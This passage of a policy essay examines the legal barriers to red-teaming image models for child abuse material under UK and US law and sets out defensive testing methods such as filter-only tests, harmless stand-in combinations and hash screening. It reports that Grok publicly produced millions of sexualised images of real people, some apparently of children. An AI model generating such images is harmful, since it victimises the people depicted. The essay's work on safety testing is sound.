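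Section 111 is meant to fill that gap by letting the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaching them an offence punishable by a fine, allow the authorisation to be suspended or withdrawn, and provide for fees.

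Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover, and the list goes well beyond child abuse:

- making, sharing or possessing indecent pictures of children, including realistic generated ones;
- possessing a CSA image-generator;
- possessing extreme pornography, or pornographic images of strangulation;
- creating a fake intimate picture of an adult without consent, asking someone else to create one, or sharing one;
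- possessing written guidance on abusing children.

The last item matters because section 75 extends the offence of possessing such guidance to advice on creating abuse images, including with AI. A red team's record of which prompts got past a filter could well count as this kind of advice, so without a defence, even possessing the notes from a test might be illegal.

DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, explains that only some of the act's provisions came into force on 29 June. Sections 111 and 112 were among them. The offence of possessing an image generator and the extended offence on written guidance were still not in force in late August.

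Section 111 protects a tester only once regulations have created the defence and the Secretary of State has authorised the tester. Without both, a British company that generated abuse images would still be committing the same offences, even if it did so to test its safeguards.

Even an authorised tester would have a defence only under British law. A company that ran the test on servers in another country, or let staff there see the results, would have to consider that country's law too. This could matter a lot, because most of the largest developers are American.

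### Nudification tools

The act treats tools for making fake intimate pictures of adults somewhat differently. Section 99, in force since 29 June, criminalises making, adapting or supplying such a tool, with a maximum sentence of three years. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on these "nudification tools".

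Section 112 does not list this offence, so the testing defence could not cover it unless ministers used their power to add it. The offence has its own defence, for people who took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the tool on a person without consent. A developer would find that hard to prove without records of having tested its safeguards, so the defence gives companies a reason to test but does not require them to.

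### Should testing be compulsory?

When the government announced the testing power in November 2025, the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed it but argued that developers should be required to test their models. The act leaves testing voluntary. The companies most likely to apply for authorisation are those that already take the problem seriously, and a careless competitor can choose not to. A company may even prefer not to know, because a bad result would create pressure to delay a release.

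The main objection to a general duty to test is that it would require many companies to produce child sexual abuse material. Each would have to store it securely, delete it reliably and find staff willing to check it. Red teamers who work with lawful violent and sexual content already report lasting distress. The duty would also fail to reach people who tune models for abuse, since they won't submit their work for inspection.

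Requiring developers to have their models tested by others, rather than test the models themselves, would avoid most of this problem. A few authorised laboratories could test models for all developers, build up experience and return only the results. Developers would learn how often their safeguards failed without holding any illegal images. This would be slower than testing in-house, and developers would have to trust the laboratories with unreleased models.

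It is harder to decide what should happen when a model fails. A company that hosts its model can add filters and have it tested again. But tests of downloadable models should include further training, and on the evidence from Creţu and colleagues, almost any model that can draw people would probably fail such a test. A law that required a pass would therefore come close to banning downloadable models that can draw people. Without that requirement, testing would mainly produce information, which would still help governments decide whether to restrict downloadable models. Supporters of compulsory testing should say whether they want a pass to be required.

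### Legal risk in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the British power, and a recent court decision gives testers very little leeway. In that case, prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion to create realistic sexual images of young children. According to the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), a lower court had dismissed one charge, for possessing the images. Its reasons were that the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may possess obscene material in their own homes, and in 2002 rejected the government's arguments for banning "virtual" CSAM that involves no real child.

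On 25 August 2026 the federal appeal court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin agreed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes the ruling as deliberately narrow. It protects private possession of images that show no real person and never leave the home. Judge Lee seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit its old decisions.

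A red team meets almost none of those conditions. Its members work for a company, show the results to colleagues and often keep them on shared servers. They also have to produce the images, and the lower court did not dismiss the charges of producing and distributing them. Testers also can't be sure in advance that a model won't reproduce a real child's face, because its training data includes images of real children.

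Federal law provides a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities. This might help an employee who comes across an illegal image by accident, but not someone running a planned test, which would need hundreds of images to measure a failure rate.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, has argued that Congress should protect companies that test their models for CSAM in good faith. She says the law now discourages work that would prevent the crime, because companies take a legal risk by looking for the problem but not by ignoring it. Prosecutors may be unlikely to charge a well-known company for honest testing, but the company's lawyers can't promise its staff that prosecutors won't.

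An offender could claim to be a tester. The British approach deals with this by requiring authorisation in advance, so a person who applies only after an arrest has no defence, but independent researchers may find authorisation slow or impossible to get. A defence that a court considers afterwards would be open to more people, but they would have to risk a trial to find out whether it applied. For material this harmful, prior authorisation seems the better choice.

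In 2025 Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would give developers limited protection from liability when they screen their training data for known CSAM. The bill could help developers remove this material from their data, but it would not let them test whether a finished model can generate it.

### Grok and the limits of the legal excuse

The argument for a safe harbour got much more attention in January 2026. In the preceding weeks, users of the social network X had asked the chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok had posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January,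 and the European Commission opened one later that month. X first limited the feature to paying users, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

In an article for the *New York Times*, Pfefferkorn used the episode to renew her call for legal protection. Legal risk could explain why a company had not measured how often its model sexualised children, but it is a poor explanation for the rest of what happened. The campaign group estimated that more than 99% of the sexualised images did not appear to show children, and a company could have tested for those legally with photographs of consenting adults. A tester who found that Grok would undress an adult on request would also have had good reason to fear that it would do the same to a child.

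A safe harbour would therefore have removed one obstacle to testing, but it wouldn't have made anyone test or act on the results. That is the strongest argument for combining legal protection with some kind of duty, at least for companies whose products let the public edit photographs of strangers.

### Safe harbours for other kinds of testing

Testers also face risks from the companies whose products they examine. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and many other researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow ordinary rules for disclosing flaws. They also proposed that companies promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal. The second promise matters to testers like Reid Southen, who lost four Midjourney accounts while testing the system for copyrighted characters.

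These promises would help with most outside testing for nudity, violence and copyright, but not for CSAM, because a company that promises not to sue still cannot stop a prosecutor. Even a promise from federal prosecutors would not bind state prosecutors. Companies could adopt the wider safe harbour immediately, but protection for CSAM testing has to come from legislation.

### What companies can test in the meantime

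A company without special protection can learn much from tests that create no illegal picture. The safest place to start is the prompt filter. A tester can disconnect the image generator, run prohibited requests through the filter and count how many it lets through. This tests only one layer of the safeguards. British companies will also need legal advice about keeping such requests once the extended offence on written guidance takes effect.

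Testers can also separately measure how often the system produces explicit pictures of adults and how well it recognises that an ordinary, fully clothed person in a picture is a child, which OpenAI measured for GPT-4o. If a model readily draws both explicit adults and realistic children, its developer should assume, without waiting for proof, that it can combine them. If it refuses nearly all explicit content, even under attack, the risk is much lower, though testers can't say by how much.

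Harmless combinations, such as a child in glasses, are useful stand-ins when comparing two versions of the same model. If a new filter doesn't reduce the rate even for the stand-in, it probably isn't worth its side effects. Glasses are easy and common, so testers would learn more from several stand-ins of varying difficulty, including some that involve the whole body or are rare in the training data.

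Before training a model, a developer can check its data against digital fingerprints of known abuse images without holding the originals. The creators of LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, did this and also searched for suspicious words. Fingerprints catch only images that someone has already identified, so they can supplement a detector of children or sexual content but can't replace it.

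The output filter is the most difficult layer to test, because a fair test needs examples of what it should block. Police forces and some child protection organisations lawfully hold such images, and the British government's database contains millions of files. One of these bodies could run a company's filter on its collection and report only the share that the filter missed. Most of the older files are photographs, so the result might not carry over exactly to generated images. But the test would directly measure how the filter performs on real abuse material, and the company's staff would never have to see or store the images.
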